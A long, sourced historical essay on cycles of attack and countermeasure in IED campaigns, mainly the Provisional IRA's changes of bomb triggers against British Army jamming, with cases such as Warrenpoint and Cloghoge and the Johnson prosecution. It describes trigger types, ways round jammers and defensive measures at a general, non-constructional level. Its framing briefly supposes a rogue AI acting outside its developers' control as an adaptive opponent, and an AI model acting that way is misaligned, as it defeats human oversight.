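# Attack and countermeasure cycles in improvised explosive devices, from Northern Ireland to Iraq and Afghanistan, and what they suggest about rogue AI

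## What is a cycle of attack and countermeasure, and how can it be measured?

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a bomb made or adapted outside normal military manufacture. Car bombs, letter bombs and most roadside bombs are IEDs. The National Research Council's *Countering the Threat of Improvised Explosive Devices* (2007) defines IEDs partly by who uses them, so a factory-made mine can count as an IED if insurgents lay it, but not if a regular army lays it unmodified. IEDs are cheap and fairly easy to build, so they suit a weak force fighting a strong one.

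In a long bombing campaign, attackers find a way to set off bombs, defenders find a way to stop it, the attackers change the bomb or the target, and the defenders must respond again. Atkinson (2007), in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, described the fight in Iraq as "a relentless cycle of measure, countermeasure and counter-countermeasure". The pattern also matters to people who worry about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and of any lawful operator, because human defenders would again face an opponent that adapts.

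The Provisional IRA, a republican paramilitary organisation, fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite the island. It faced the local police and the British Army, whose operation there began in 1969 and, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operation Banner* (2006), peaked at 28,000 soldiers in the summer of 1972. The IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, and the Good Friday Agreement followed in 1998. In Iraq, the contest began within days of the American-led invasion, when a bomb in a taxi killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf on March 29, 2003. The attackers there were never one organisation, and a senior defense official told Atkinson of at least 160 insurgent cells. Wilson's 2007 briefing for the US Congress, *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan*, reported that American intelligence officials blamed Sunni insurgents for most IED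 attacks on US forces, and that the Pentagon suspected Iran of supplying some of the most lethal bombs, which Iran denied. In Afghanistan, where American forces had been fighting since October 2001, the Taliban seem to have picked up some of their techniques from Iraq. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), set up in 2006, led the Pentagon's effort against IEDs.

### Triggers and defences

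Much of the contest is over the trigger, the means of setting off the bomb. The United Nations Mine Action Service's *IED Lexicon* sorts triggers into three families: time, command and victim-operated.

A timer sets off the bomb after a fixed delay. The attacker can be far away by then but cannot wait for a particular patrol to pass, so timers mostly suit buildings and other fixed targets. With a command trigger, a person chooses the moment. A command wire carries the signal through a cable, which radio defences cannot affect but which leads back towards the attacker. A radio trigger needs no cable, but its signal can be blocked. A victim-operated bomb goes off when the person or vehicle it harms disturbs it, for example by pressing on it or pulling a line. Nobody has to keep watch over it, but it can be set off by civilians as well as soldiers. UNMAS also classes most other sensors as victim-operated,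 because they react to a change around the bomb, such as heat, light or movement. Wilson reported that insurgents were using infrared sensors of this kind and that they resisted American jamming better than radio triggers did.

Defences work at different stages, from before a bomb is built to after it explodes. A jammer is a transmitter that stops a radio signal from reaching the bomb. Armour absorbs or deflects the blast, and the heavy American trucks known as MRAPs (Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles) were built to do this for explosions from below. Search teams use their eyes, dogs and sensors to find the bomb, or traces of explosive, before it goes off. Governments restrict the sale of explosives and their ingredients, or change a commercial product so that it makes a less effective bomb. Forensic scientists examine fragments and residues to learn how a device worked and who built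 it. The police or army can arrest bomb-makers, which deprives the group of their skill as well as their labour.

American officers used the phrase "left of boom" for efforts to stop an attack at the earlier points in this chain, before there is a bomb in the road. *Breaching the Fortress Wall*, a 2007 RAND study by Jackson, Chalk and colleagues, reports that security officials in several countries said informers and agents mattered more than any technology. But technology leaves the clearest record of moves and countermoves, so measurements based on that record may understate the role of informers and agents.

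### One turn of the cycle, and two clocks

In a simplified case, an insurgent group starts using radio triggers, and the first few bombs go off before the army knows how they work. The army recovers a device that failed, identifies the type of trigger, and commissions a jammer. It tests the jammer, buys it in quantity and ships it to one unit after another, so at first only some patrols are protected. The group notices that some of its bombs have stopped working.

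A group whose bombs stop working does not necessarily know why. From a distance, a fault in the bomb looks much the same as a jammer in the passing vehicle. RAND, drawing on a former IRA member's memoir, describes a period when the organisation's bombs stopped detonating as planned and it had no practical way to find the cause. The IRA eventually succeeded through trial and error, which was slow and expensive. Once a group has a workable answer, whether a different signal or a trigger that uses no radio, the army again faces a device it does not understand.

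Two intervals measure most of a cycle of attack and countermeasure. Fielding time runs from the first use of a new attack method to the wide deployment of a defence against it. Response time runs from the fielding of a defence to the attackers' first workable way round it. RAND calls response time a window of effectiveness. A defence saves lives during this window even if the attackers later beat it.

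Fielding time and response time both matter because together they determine how much of the time the defence is ahead. Suppose defenders take F months to field a countermeasure, attackers take R months to respond, and the two sides alternate. A full cycle lasts F + R months and the defence is ahead for R of them, so the protected share of the time is R / (F + R). With a fielding time of twelve months and a response time of three (invented figures), that share is 20 percent. Halving the fielding time to six months raises it to a third, and so does doubling the response time to six months with fielding still at twelve. Slowing the attackers down by some factor is therefore worth as much as speeding up procurement by the same factor, at least in this simple model, which assumes that every defence arrives everywhere at once and each new bomb is as deadly as the last.

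Neither assumption holds in real campaigns. A defence that attackers have got round may still be useful, because it has forced them from their preferred method to one that is clumsier or more dangerous to use. The definitions also make attackers look quicker, even if the engineers on both sides are equally good. The attackers' time is counted until they have one workable method, perhaps in a single cell, while the defenders' time is counted until most of the force has the equipment. This is partly a flaw in the measure and partly a fair picture of the problem, since attackers need to find only one gap in defences that have to cover every road.

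The National Research Council judged that attackers have typically adapted faster than their opponents could deploy countermeasures. Wilson reported that, according to several Pentagon officials, protective equipment sometimes seemed to lose some of its effect after only a few months in Iraq. The claim is tentative and reached Wilson through press reports, but it suggests that the cycle took roughly months, whereas large weapons programmes take years.

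### Inventing, going back, and going elsewhere

Attackers can respond quickly to a new defence without being clever. They can invent something, revive something old, or leave the defence alone and strike in another way, and these options take very different amounts of effort and resources.

Inventing a new weapon is riskier and much slower than returning to an old one, because attackers already know how to use the old one. When walls and cordons kept the IRA's bombs away from police stations, it developed mortars that could send explosives over them. As jamming improved, it returned to plain command wires, which it had used before radio triggers. Andrew Mumford notes in a 2015 conference report, *How terrorist groups 'learn'*, that the Real IRA, a later splinter group, took up the letter bomb again years after it had fallen out of fashion. Anyone measuring response times should therefore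 check which methods the attackers already knew, because a response within a few weeks may reflect a group's history more than its inventiveness.

Displacement means that attackers switch to other targets, places or weapons instead of defeating the defence. The IRA's turn to sniping is an example, and one account that RAND cites explains it as a reaction to the Army's success in jamming radio-controlled bombs. The jamming worked, but attacks by other means continued to kill soldiers.

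Research on terrorism is thin, but it does not show that displacement always happens or that it always cancels what a defence achieves. CrimeSolutions, a review service of the US Justice Department, found that tighter airport security had no statistically significant effect on the combined number of hijackings and other attacks. Other kinds of attack may have increased as hijacking became harder. The result is consistent with full displacement, but also with a modest benefit that the data were too noisy to detect. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether hardening targets inside the United States after September 11 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and the evidence did not support this. Neither finding concerns roadside bombs in a war zone, where attackers have many soft targets within walking distance, but both are reasons to look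 for displacement case by case rather than assume it.

RAND studied four sets of groups (the IRA, Palestinian organisations, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia) and sorted their reactions by what the attackers changed. It arrived at four counter-strategies:

- Change practices. The IRA kept guns in central stores, handed them out just before an operation and took them back straight afterwards, so that matching a bullet to a gun did little to convict any one person.
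- Change technology. As the Army's jammers improved, the IRA altered the radio signals that set off its bombs.
- Avoid the defence. The IRA moved some of its attacks from well-guarded areas to less guarded ones.
- Attack the defence. In 1992 the IRA bombed Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory and badly damaged it.

The categories overlap, as RAND admits. A mortar is both a new technology and a way to avoid a wall. The categories also don't separate new inventions from returns to older methods. A command wire and a new kind of sensor both count as changes of technology, though the command wire required no invention. The list is most useful for checking whether defenders have planned for all four strategies. A jammer designed only against the next radio trigger addresses just one.

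### What it means to lead

People who say one side was "ahead" in these contests can mean at least three things, and their disagreements are often about what the word means.

One meaning is the initiative, or which side acts and which side reacts. Atkinson meant this when he wrote of a "fitful struggle to regain the initiative", and he thought the American effort had been defensive and reactive for years. Response and fielding times are directly relevant to this meaning.

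A second measure is whether a side can cause or prevent harm without unacceptable losses of money, lives or support. Atkinson, using figures from military sources, reports that by late September 2007 insurgents in Iraq had carried out more than 81,000 IED attacks, and that IEDs had caused nearly two-thirds of about 3,100 American combat deaths. That is roughly one American death for every forty attacks. The ratio is crude, since many of the bombs were aimed at Iraqis, but it shows that a side can hold the initiative even when most of its attacks kill none of the enemy. The Pentagon's main counter-IED agency, meanwhile, had spent nearly $10 billion in four years. Attackers also suffered losses. Mumford reports that experiments with new bombs killed some of the IRA's own members, and RAND notes that when the IRA built bigger bombs to overwhelm stronger defences, the blasts damaged the homes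 of people whose support it wanted.

The third meaning is reaching one's political aim. In a foreword to *Operation Banner*, General Sir Mike Jackson, then head of the British Army, counted Northern Ireland among the very few campaigns against an irregular force that a developed country's military had brought to "a successful conclusion". The same Ministry of Defence study predicts that history will rank the IRA among the most effective terrorist organisations ever. These judgements are compatible, because an organisation can be very good at bombing and still not achieve its political aim. The political result is also weak evidence about bombs and jammers, since elections, money and exhaustion all contributed to it.

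### What the open record cannot show

Both sides had good reasons to hide the dates and results needed to measure the cycle. Wilson explains that the Pentagon tightly controlled data on IEDs so that attackers would get no feedback on which designs worked. This secrecy was a defence, because an attacker who cannot diagnose a failure takes longer to respond. It may also have slowed the defenders, since some people in industry complained that they could not get the information they needed to build better equipment.

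The public information comes from sources with particular slants. Atkinson drew on more than 140 interviews, most of them anonymous, and asked ten senior serving or retired officers to review the findings for accuracy and security. Much of RAND's material on the IRA comes from memoirs, journalism and interviews with unnamed police and soldiers. The Ministry of Defence study is an army's account of its own campaign. Its team had better access than Atkinson or RAND, including to 416 reports that units wrote after their tours, but it consisted of three officers working for six months, and they state that the result is neither a history nor a record of tactical detail.

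RAND's choice of cases also introduces bias. It picked groups that had survived a wide range of defences, because they would offer the most examples of adaptation. This leaves out groups that a defence defeated early. Some defences that never failed are probably missing too, since governments have good reason to keep quiet about defences that still work. Both gaps make attackers look more adaptable than a complete record might.

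The dates have a similar problem. "First use" in the open literature usually means the first use that somebody noticed and wrote about. If a jammer went into service a year before any journalist heard of it, a response time counted from the press report will be a year too short. The National Research Council committee also knew of nothing in the scientific literature in 2007 that evaluated whether IED countermeasures worked.

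## How did the Provisional IRA change its triggers as the British Army learned to block them?

After its first radio triggers, the IRA changed its signals several times and tried triggers that the British Army's jammers did not cover, then returned to command wires. By the early 1990s some of its members in South Armagh, a strongly republican district on the border, were shooting at patrols with rifles instead.

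The order of these steps is clearer than their dates. The Ministry of Defence study describes the contest in general terms and dates few of the steps. RAND lists more of them but relies heavily on three books by journalists, Mark Urban's *Big Boys' Rules*, Toby Harnden's *Bandit Country* and Tony Geraghty's *The Irish War*. Several dates in the table below are the latest possible ones, based on when a book describing the device was published. For example, a device that appears in a book from 1975 must have existed by then. The date for the radar trigger comes from *Hi-tech* (Younge, 2025), an article on an Irish history website.

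| Date | IRA method | Army defence | IRA's next response |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1975 | Radio triggers using civilian equipment | Transmitters meant to set the bombs off early | Coded signals, common by the late 1970s |
| 1970s onwards | Radio triggers, coded and uncoded | Jammers for patrols and vehicles | Repeated changes of frequency and code |
| 1980s | One new device, type not public | New patrol tactics within a week, modified equipment within a month | None on record; the device was effectively obsolete within three months |
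| By 1990 | Radar detectors and photographic flash units as triggers | Not public for these devices; the Army usually issued detectors first and jammers later | Other triggers that need no radio |
| By 1992 | Command wires again | Searches, aerial photography, irregular patrol routes | More use of rifles |
| 1990 to 1997 | Single rifle shots in South Armagh and Fermanagh | Better patrolling, helicopters, an operation to catch the gunmen | Ceasefire in 1997, after the arrest of one team |

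The triggers in the table overlapped in time more than its rows can show. There is no sign that the IRA ever gave up a trigger everywhere at once, and one unit may well have been laying wires in the same month that another was trying a new radio signal. Few units invented new devices. Gill (2017), in *Tactical Innovation and the Provisional Irish Republican Army*, found that the organisation's radical bomb innovations first appeared in only two areas of operations and in only seven of the campaign's 29 years. Most IRA members in most years, then, adapted by copying a device from somewhere else or going back to one they already knew.

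### Radio triggers and the first defences

A radio trigger let a bomber choose when to detonate without laying a wire that soldiers could follow. In *Micro-Patterns of Violence*, an Oxford thesis on the IRA's first ten years, Kowalski argues that the organisation chose tactics by weighing whether they would hit the target, spare people who were not targets, and let the attackers get away. Radio triggers did fairly well on all three counts, at least until the Army could interfere with them.

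The first radio-controlled bombs used equipment that anyone could buy. According to the Ministry of Defence, simple countermeasures were possible, and the hard part was manufacturing them, issuing them and getting every soldier at risk to use them.

One early defence was a transmitter that swept through a range of signals to try to set off any bomb before soldiers reached it. RAND cites two 1975 books for this, one of them a memoir by Seán MacStiofáin, an early leader of the IRA. The method is dangerous in a town, because the bomb still explodes and the soldiers cannot control who is near it. It is unclear how widely the Army used it. The Ministry of Defence's study lists "initiation" as one of four strands in the early technical response, alongside detection, jamming and surveillance. But in a passage on bomb disposal, the Ministry says the Army never made precautionary detonation a policy,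 because the IRA had obvious ways to counter it. The Army may have used the transmitters in some places without making them standard, or the two passages may be about different procedures.

Jamming keeps a bomb from going off and leaves it in place. The Army gave patrols electronic equipment almost as soon as it understood the threat. When a new kind of signal appeared, soldiers generally got detectors first, which could only warn them, and then jammers once engineers had worked out how to block the signal. The Army found it best to design the equipment to be carried on a soldier's back and then adapt it for vehicles. Some sets protected one soldier, others a small team, and others the whole patrol, so protection depended partly on how the patrol moved.

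On 25 June 1979, Humphrey Atkins, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, told the British Parliament that 20 IRA bombs in 1978 and 7 in 1979 up to 19 June were believed to have had radio triggers (Hansard, 1979). At the 1978 rate there would have been about nine by that date, so the difference is too small to show a real decline. The figures do not include how many of the bombs worked or how many encountered a jammer.

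Twenty bombs a year, or about one every two and a half weeks, is enough for the Army to have known the threat well, but it was a small part of the bombing. By 2007, Army teams had made safe more than 6,300 IEDs in Northern Ireland, an average of over 160 a year, not counting the bombs that exploded.

The IRA answered the jammers by changing its frequencies and codes, and it looked for ways to use the Army's equipment against it. A jammer has to transmit, which can give away its position, and MacStiofáin claimed in his 1975 memoir that the IRA had learned to home in on the Army's signals. Other writers cited by RAND say the Army located bombers by their transmissions. Both claims are plausible, but MacStiofáin, as a former IRA leader, had good reason to exaggerate.

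The evidence is firmer for what happened when one side obtained the other's equipment. A British soldier once lost a piece of patrol equipment, and the IRA found it, analysed it and developed a countermeasure that killed at least one soldier. The unit did not report the loss until the end of its tour. The Ministry of Defence gives this account, although it reflects badly on its own side. It does not give the year, but short tours lasted about four months for most of the campaign, so the IRA may have had a head start of months.

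The Army was sometimes lucky too. In the 1980s soldiers came across components of a new IRA device and passed them to scientists. The Army changed its patrol tactics within a week and had modified equipment in service within a month. Within three months the device was effectively obsolete, and none of its type worked against a patrol again. RUSI's *Terrorism and the IED* explains that capture can make a new type of device ineffective, which is why bomb-making groups limit how many people know about new designs.

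This is the Army's best example and probably not typical. It began with a chance find, and the Ministry of Defence chose it to illustrate a system it calls "a war winner". But the system did put intelligence officers, scientists, trainers and equipment buyers in effect under one headquarters in Northern Ireland. The number of scientists working directly on radio bombs grew more than sevenfold at one stage, and the headquarters' scientific staff could sometimes predict what IRA technicians would try next.

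### Warrenpoint, August 1979

The IRA's deadliest attack on the Army came two months after Atkins gave those figures. On 27 August 1979 a convoy of paratroopers was driving to Newry past Warrenpoint, beside the water that separates Northern Ireland from the Republic. As the last truck passed a parked hay trailer, a bomb in the trailer exploded and killed six soldiers. Reinforcements arrived by road and helicopter, and officers gathered at a gatehouse across the road. A second bomb destroyed the gatehouse and killed 12 more soldiers, including the commanding officer of the Queen's Own Highlanders. On the same day the IRA killed the Queen's cousin Lord Mountbatten and three other people with a bomb on a boat off County Sligo.

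Younge reports a republican claim that both attacks were the first to use a new coding system, developed in the United States, that got past the Army's jammers. The article links the system to Richard Clark Johnson, an American engineer who helped the IRA. If the claim is true, Warrenpoint is a clear example of the cycle, because the Army had jammed radio triggers, the IRA found a new signal, and 18 soldiers died before the Army could respond.

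The forensic reports that Younge quotes don't fit this very well. One, on the gatehouse bomb, infers radio control from a recovered fragment and describes the likely equipment as common in the mid to late 1970s. It also says the signal was "suitably coded to prevent premature or accidental initiation", and treats this as normal for the period. Such a code keeps stray signals from setting off the bomb, and would also have helped protect it against the Army's old sweeping transmitters. It would not necessarily beat a jammer, which drowns out the real signal rather than imitating it.

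The evidence on the first bomb is thinner. The Northern Ireland forensic laboratory found no trace of the trigger in the debris. Its scientists thought radio most likely because there were no wires and they had often seen radio triggers in those years. Soon after the first explosion, police in the Republic stopped two men on a motorcycle in the hills and found circumstantial evidence against them, but nothing that tied them directly to the bombs. The transmitter was also missing, so the scientists had no complete trigger in which they could have recognised a new code, and the reports can't rule one out either.

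Younge's technical account gives two different figures for the signals that the Army was jamming. It also quotes a passage from A. R. Oppenheimer's *IRA: The Bombs and the Bullets* in which the jammers work against command wires, which no jammer can do. The losses don't prove Younge's claim that the Army's countermeasures had failed, because an ordinary radio bomb would have caused the same losses in a convoy whose jammer was missing or switched off. The bombers very likely used radio control. They may also have used a new code that defeated jamming, but that is unproven.

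The Army's predictability may have contributed more to the death toll than the trigger did. By Younge's account, the IRA expected the Army to use the gatehouse as a control point because the Army had done so after an attack three years earlier. The bomb that relied on this prediction caused two-thirds of the deaths. Better jamming might have stopped that bomb too, but using a different control point might also have prevented those deaths.

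Warrenpoint also makes it hard to measure the contest by counting bombs. The Ministry of Defence calculated that nine bombs, including the two at Warrenpoint, caused 37 percent of the Army's deaths from terrorism in Northern Ireland from the day of that attack onward. Apart from a handful of such attacks, very few IEDs after 1980 killed or wounded more than one or two soldiers at a time. Many soldiers could therefore still die even if a defence worked on most days, because the IRA needed to find only one gap every year or two.

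### Cloghoge, October 1990

The best-known case of a trigger outside the jammed bands is the attack on the Army's permanent checkpoint at Cloghoge, on the main road south of Newry. In the early hours of 24 October 1990, IRA members dragged a sick 65-year-old man from his bed because he sometimes serviced cars for police officers. They made him drive a van carrying a large bomb to the checkpoint.

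*Ranger Cyril Smith is killed in Newry*, an account on the Royal Irish regimental website, describes what happened next. The van pulled up at 4:09 a.m., and the driver leapt out and shouted that there was a bomb. Ranger Smith, the soldier on duty in the road, led the driver to safety and alerted the others, then ran back to make sure they had got out. The bomb exploded as he passed the van, killing him. Another page on the site calls the attack a proxy bomb, the usual name for a bomb that someone delivers under threat.

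Neither regimental page describes the trigger. Younge, citing Oppenheimer, writes that an IRA member across the road set off the bomb with a radar signal, and that the checkpoint's jammers covered only ordinary radio control. RAND, citing Urban, Harnden and Geraghty, lists radar detectors and photographic flash units among the triggers that the IRA adopted in response to jamming, but it does not mention Cloghoge. So several writers support the claim that the IRA had radar triggers, but the claim that it used one at Cloghoge rests on Oppenheimer's book as cited in Younge's article, which is shaky on details. For example, Younge has Smith running forward to stop the vehicle, which differs from the regiment's account.

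If the radar story is right, the jammers at Cloghoge worked as designed. The defenders had to decide in advance which signals to block, and they had not included radar, so the IRA could use it as a trigger without needing a stronger signal or a cleverer code.

But a new trigger would have been little use unless the IRA could get the van to the soldiers. On the same night the IRA forced another man, Patsy Gillespie, to drive a bomb to the Buncrana Road checkpoint outside Derry, where it killed him and five soldiers. A third bomb, in Omagh, failed to explode. Whatever set off the Buncrana Road bomb, it reached the checkpoint because its driver was a victim. As RAND points out, forcing victims to drive also defeated entry passes, databases of suspect vehicles and the surveillance of known IRA members, all of which depend on the driver being the attacker.

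In 1977 the Army's own scientific adviser recommended having no permanent checkpoints, because as far as anyone knew they had never caught a known suspect or a weapon. The IRA drove round them, and soldiers who stayed in one place made good targets. Military staff rejected the advice at first, partly on the reasonable ground that checkpoints reassured some of the public. The Ministry of Defence adds that the officer responsible later returned to Northern Ireland, where one of the checkpoints in his area was attacked. By then the checkpoints had still produced no arrests or finds.

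After the Buncrana Road bombing, specialists improved the layout of checkpoints and observation posts, down to the position of screens and alarm buttons. The IRA gave up proxy bombs, although they still worked, because its own supporters would not put up with them. The Ministry of Defence connects the change with public outrage, which was worst when the driver died.

### Back to wires, and on to rifles

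To find command wires, the Army photographed the countryside from the air, sent out specialist search teams and taught every infantry soldier a quick search method. It also tried to keep patrols from using the same route twice. The IRA would watch for weeks to see whether a unit was falling into a pattern, and would call off an attack at the last minute if anything changed.

The return to wires therefore had drawbacks. RAND's account of it relies on Urban's 1992 book and an interview with a former member of the security forces, so the shift happened by the early 1990s at the latest. No public source gives a firmer date or shows how complete the shift was.

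Victim-operated bombs needed no radio either. There were thousands of burnt-out houses in Belfast and Derry in the early 1970s, and the IRA laid booby traps in them, knowing that soldiers would go in and that civilians mostly would not. It also trapped empty barns in the countryside, where patrols liked to shelter from the rain. The Army's first remedy was a rule to stay out of derelict buildings, which cost nothing and saved lives. Later, according to Geraghty, the IRA built devices that searching soldiers' metal detectors would set off.

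The move to sniping is harder to interpret. On 16 March 1990 an IRA gunman hit a soldier near Crossmaglen with a single shot from a heavy-calibre rifle at 850 metres. Between August 1992 and December 1993, single shots killed six soldiers and three police officers in South Armagh and Fermanagh. The Ministry of Defence attributes the attacks to two IRA teams, who mostly fired from 200 to 300 metres with an ordinary military calibre, and attributes the 1990 shot to luck. Its account differs from the legend that grew up around one American-trained marksman who could kill from a mile away.

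Harnden attributes the shift to jamming. The Ministry of Defence partly agrees, calling the attacks an effective response, for a period, to both the Army's jammers and its watchtowers along the border. These judgements may not be independent. Younge writes that Harnden had full cooperation from the Army and police for *Bandit Country*, so both accounts could come from the same officers.

The IRA had also been shooting at soldiers since the start of the campaign. In the early 1970s its gunmen fought long battles in the streets, which the Army usually won through greater numbers. They then switched to quick shots at short range. Between 1987 and 1991 they carried out 34 long-range attacks with automatic weapons in the countryside, with very little effect. The sniping of 1992 and 1993 looks like an improvement on these attacks as well as a substitute for bombs. Effective jamming would have made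 rifles more attractive, but it can't fully explain the sniping.

The Ministry of Defence found no concrete evidence that sniping made Army operations in South Armagh less effective. But it also records that for a period ordinary patrols there went out only with at least two helicopters overhead, which used up scarce flying hours and restricted what the troops could do. That sounds like a real effect, even if nine deaths in fifteen months were few by the standards of the 1970s. In April 1997, after a gunman wounded a police officer at Forkhill, a special operation used an ordinary patrol as a lure, which led to the arrest of one of the sniper teams. The IRA's final ceasefire followed in July.

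### Walls, armour and bomb disposal

Triggers were one part of the contest, and some of the Army's successes in other parts led to larger explosions. In May 1971 the security forces searched every quarry in Northern Ireland, and tight police control over blasting then largely cut off the IRA's supply of commercial explosives. The IRA turned to homemade explosives, which were weaker, so it needed far more of them for each bomb and cars to carry the load. The Ministry of Defence traces the spread of car bombs in the early 1970s to this change.

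In response to car bombs, the authorities closed off the centre of Belfast with gates at night and banned unattended parking by day. The IRA sometimes left a bomb as close to the barrier as it could get, accepting that it would do less damage. It also switched to small incendiary devices that a person could carry through a checkpoint. In its 1984 attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher at a Brighton hotel, it used a timer with a delay of weeks and planted the bomb before there was any security cordon.

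The IRA built mortars to get over walls, but they took years to become dangerous. It first fired its Mark 10 mortar at the Newtownhamilton base in March 1979 and had its first major success with the weapon in February 1985, when it killed nine police officers at Newry police station. The mortar's range was short, so the Army could watch likely firing points, patrol them irregularly and install alarms. Stronger buildings also worked, but they were so expensive that only a few bases, such as Crossmaglen, got them. Those six years, compared with the weeks the Army took to deal with its captured device, suggest that the IRA found it harder to make a new weapon effective than to make one work at all.

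As the Army put more armour on its vehicles, the IRA made weapons with shaped charges, which concentrate an explosion so that it pierces armour. It dropped some of them from walkways and roofs. The Army kept vehicles away from such places where it could, posted sentries in the roof hatches and sent soldiers on foot alongside. In South Armagh it banned troops from travelling openly by road for many years and moved them by helicopter instead. This took most patrols out of reach of roadside bombs, but for several years Northern Ireland used more than half of the flying hours of all Britain's transport helicopters. The IRA tried hard to get anti-aircraft missiles, but the one it fired in July 1991 missed.

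The IRA also targeted the soldiers who dealt with its bombs. It gave shorter warnings and set shorter timers, which left less time to make a device safe. It built booby traps into its bombs and planted second bombs to hit the people who came to help. Belfast at one point had three bomb disposal teams, so a few real bombs among many hoaxes could keep all of them busy while another device went off.

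Twenty members of the British Army's bomb disposal teams died in Northern Ireland, most of them in the early 1970s. *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis, examines why the work became safer even as the IRA's devices became more advanced. After reviewing each fatal incident, it concludes that the most important changes were in how the teams thought. At first, one or two men worked on a device by hand. After each death, the teams revised their rules to anticipate what the bomber wanted them to do. If this is right, defenders gained a lasting advantage in one part of the contest, mainly through procedures that the IRA could not capture and take apart.

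However, the National Academies date the peak of IRA bombing to between 1972 and 1976, so the teams also had fewer bombs to deal with in later years and would probably have lost fewer people even with their old methods. Comparing deaths per bomb handled from year to year would help to separate the two explanations.

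## Where did the IRA's technical knowledge come from, and what did adapting cost?

The IRA kept up with the Army's scientists by relying on a handful of technical specialists, some of whom lived abroad. Horgan and Taylor (1997), in *The provisional Irish republican army*, put the organisation's active membership at no more than a few hundred at a time, supported by thousands of helpers. Its headquarters had ten departments and 50 to 60 staff. The Engineering department had a director and four or five assistants, who coordinated research and development on all the IRA's weapons.

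These numbers are for the mid-1990s and come mostly from unnamed security officials, who admitted that the IRA's overlapping commands confused them. The officials may also have made the IRA seem more organized than it was. But the police did keep finding people with the right skills. Irish police arrested a telecommunications technician while he was making electronics for bombs, and in 1996 the security forces believed that the IRA's main engineer was a Dublin electrician.

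The IRA's technical team could be small because manufacturers had already done most of the engineering. Anyone could buy hobby radio sets and the detectors that warn drivers of police radar, and a good technician can adapt a product he could not have designed. The Army's scientists had to find a defence against whichever product the IRA picked.

The specialists also had somewhere fairly safe to work. Younge places the main workshops in South Armagh and on the Cooley peninsula, just south of the border, where British soldiers had no authority. Further south, the IRA trained recruits, including bomb-makers, and stored weapons. Irish police searched for the stores, and a large operation in 1992 uncovered substantial arms dumps, but Horgan and Taylor saw no marked effect on the IRA's attacks. Ackerman, in *The Provisional Irish Republican Army* (2016), credits the mortar programme's success to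 good organisation and access to materials, expertise and workspace. The mortars took years to become dangerous, and a group that had to move its workshop every few weeks would have struggled to sustain that work.

Peter Eamon Maguire, who spells his name McGuire in his memoir, was an aircraft engineer who worked for airlines abroad. Younge quotes his account of testing devices in a Middle Eastern desert for range, reliability and resistance to countermeasures. He used his seven weeks' annual leave to check them in Ireland. He expected some of his systems to last six to twelve months before the British beat them, and claims that they lasted eight years. Maguire had reason to boast, and the passage covers communications equipment as well as bombs. If his account is even roughly right, some rounds of the contest were much slower than stories of rapid move and countermove suggest.

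The IRA also learned from its opponents. According to RAND, the IRA sent well-known members into an area to see how the security forces would react, and it picked up police methods from members who had been arrested and tried.

### Richard Clark Johnson

The American part of this work is the best documented, because it ended in court. Richard Clark Johnson was an electrical engineer with a master's degree who had worked for the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and Northrop. *United States v. Johnson* (1991), the First Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, sets out the facts as the jury could have found them. On that account, he developed bomb technology for the IRA from 1978 until his arrest in July 1989. From 1986 he worked in a basement workshop at his parents' house on Cape Cod.

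Between 1981 and 1986 Johnson wrote to Maguire in Dublin about obtaining and improving remote-controlled bombs. Christina Reid, another electrical engineer, worked for a defence-related firm in California. From 1983 she carried parts and messages to Ireland, and she used a false address and social security number to rent a post office box for the letters. In December 1988 she introduced Johnson by telephone to Martin Quigley, an Irish citizen living in the United States, who wanted help with a missile to bring down British helicopters. Quigley said on the call that Johnson had helped "us out of these situations before". He also repeated Maguire's remark that the two older engineers were always about ten years ahead of everybody else.

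In June 1990, after a 28-day trial, the jury convicted all three of conspiring to export bomb equipment without a licence and of conspiring to destroy British helicopters. It also convicted Johnson of making and exporting the equipment, and convicted both Johnson and Quigley on a charge related to the workshop. Johnson got ten years and Quigley eight. A fourth defendant, Gerald Hoy, had pleaded guilty.

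Johnson denied making weapons. Around 1999, shortly before his release, he told Jim Smith of the *Irish Echo*, an Irish American newspaper, that he had first visited Ireland in 1976 and had befriended people with IRA connections, some of whom asked him technical questions, mainly about radio equipment. He said the FBI had taken "radio junk out of my cellar" that anyone could buy in a shop, and that there had been no explosives, missiles or bombs. He also accused the Northern Ireland police of lying at the trial.

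Johnson's lawyers had made a similar argument on appeal, that hobby and electronics shops sold virtually everything in the case. The judges replied that the sophistication lay in the defendants' "skill in making extraordinary the ordinary". Both sides could be right about the parts, since the IRA's method depended on ordinary products. But the argument doesn't help Johnson much, because most of the evidence, according to the First Circuit, was what he and the others had written or had said on the telephone.

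The verdict does not establish how much he contributed to the IRA's bombs. The court noted that from August 1983 the authorities in Northern Ireland recovered the remains of bombs that used a type of signal he had worked on. But its opinion does not mention Warrenpoint, and the letters to Maguire begin two years after that attack. Quigley's lawyers conceded that their client and Hoy had a preliminary design for the helicopter missile that was enough to begin construction, and the court describes nothing more advanced.

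The IRA could have learned a good deal from Johnson's prosecution. According to the District of Massachusetts' *Report and Recommendation*, a magistrate judge's April 1990 opinion on the wiretaps, the defence received all the logs and transcripts and had access to the tapes. The government also had to reveal where it had listened. It withheld its wiretap applications, which explained why it suspected him, after the Attorney General swore that releasing them would harm national security. Evidence that convicts one bomb-maker can show others how to avoid being caught, so prosecutors often have to choose how much to reveal.

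### Allegations about British agents

Some people allege that British agents inside the IRA helped it obtain trigger technology, which would make the British state one of its suppliers. Younge asks a narrower question. He places Peter Keeley, an Army agent, in the gang that abducted the driver for the Cloghoge bombing in 1990, and asks why, with an agent involved, the Army had no warning that the IRA could get past its jammers. Keeley, a former soldier from Newry, became an agent in the 1980s and later wrote a memoir under the name Kevin Fulton, which Younge quotes on the events of that night.

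Keeley may have known about the trigger without having supplied it, or he may not have known about it at all. Under the IRA's intelligence manual, which Horgan and Taylor quote, officers were to give members only the information they needed. Keeley may also have reported the trigger to handlers who kept quiet to protect him. Younge offers no document that settles the question.

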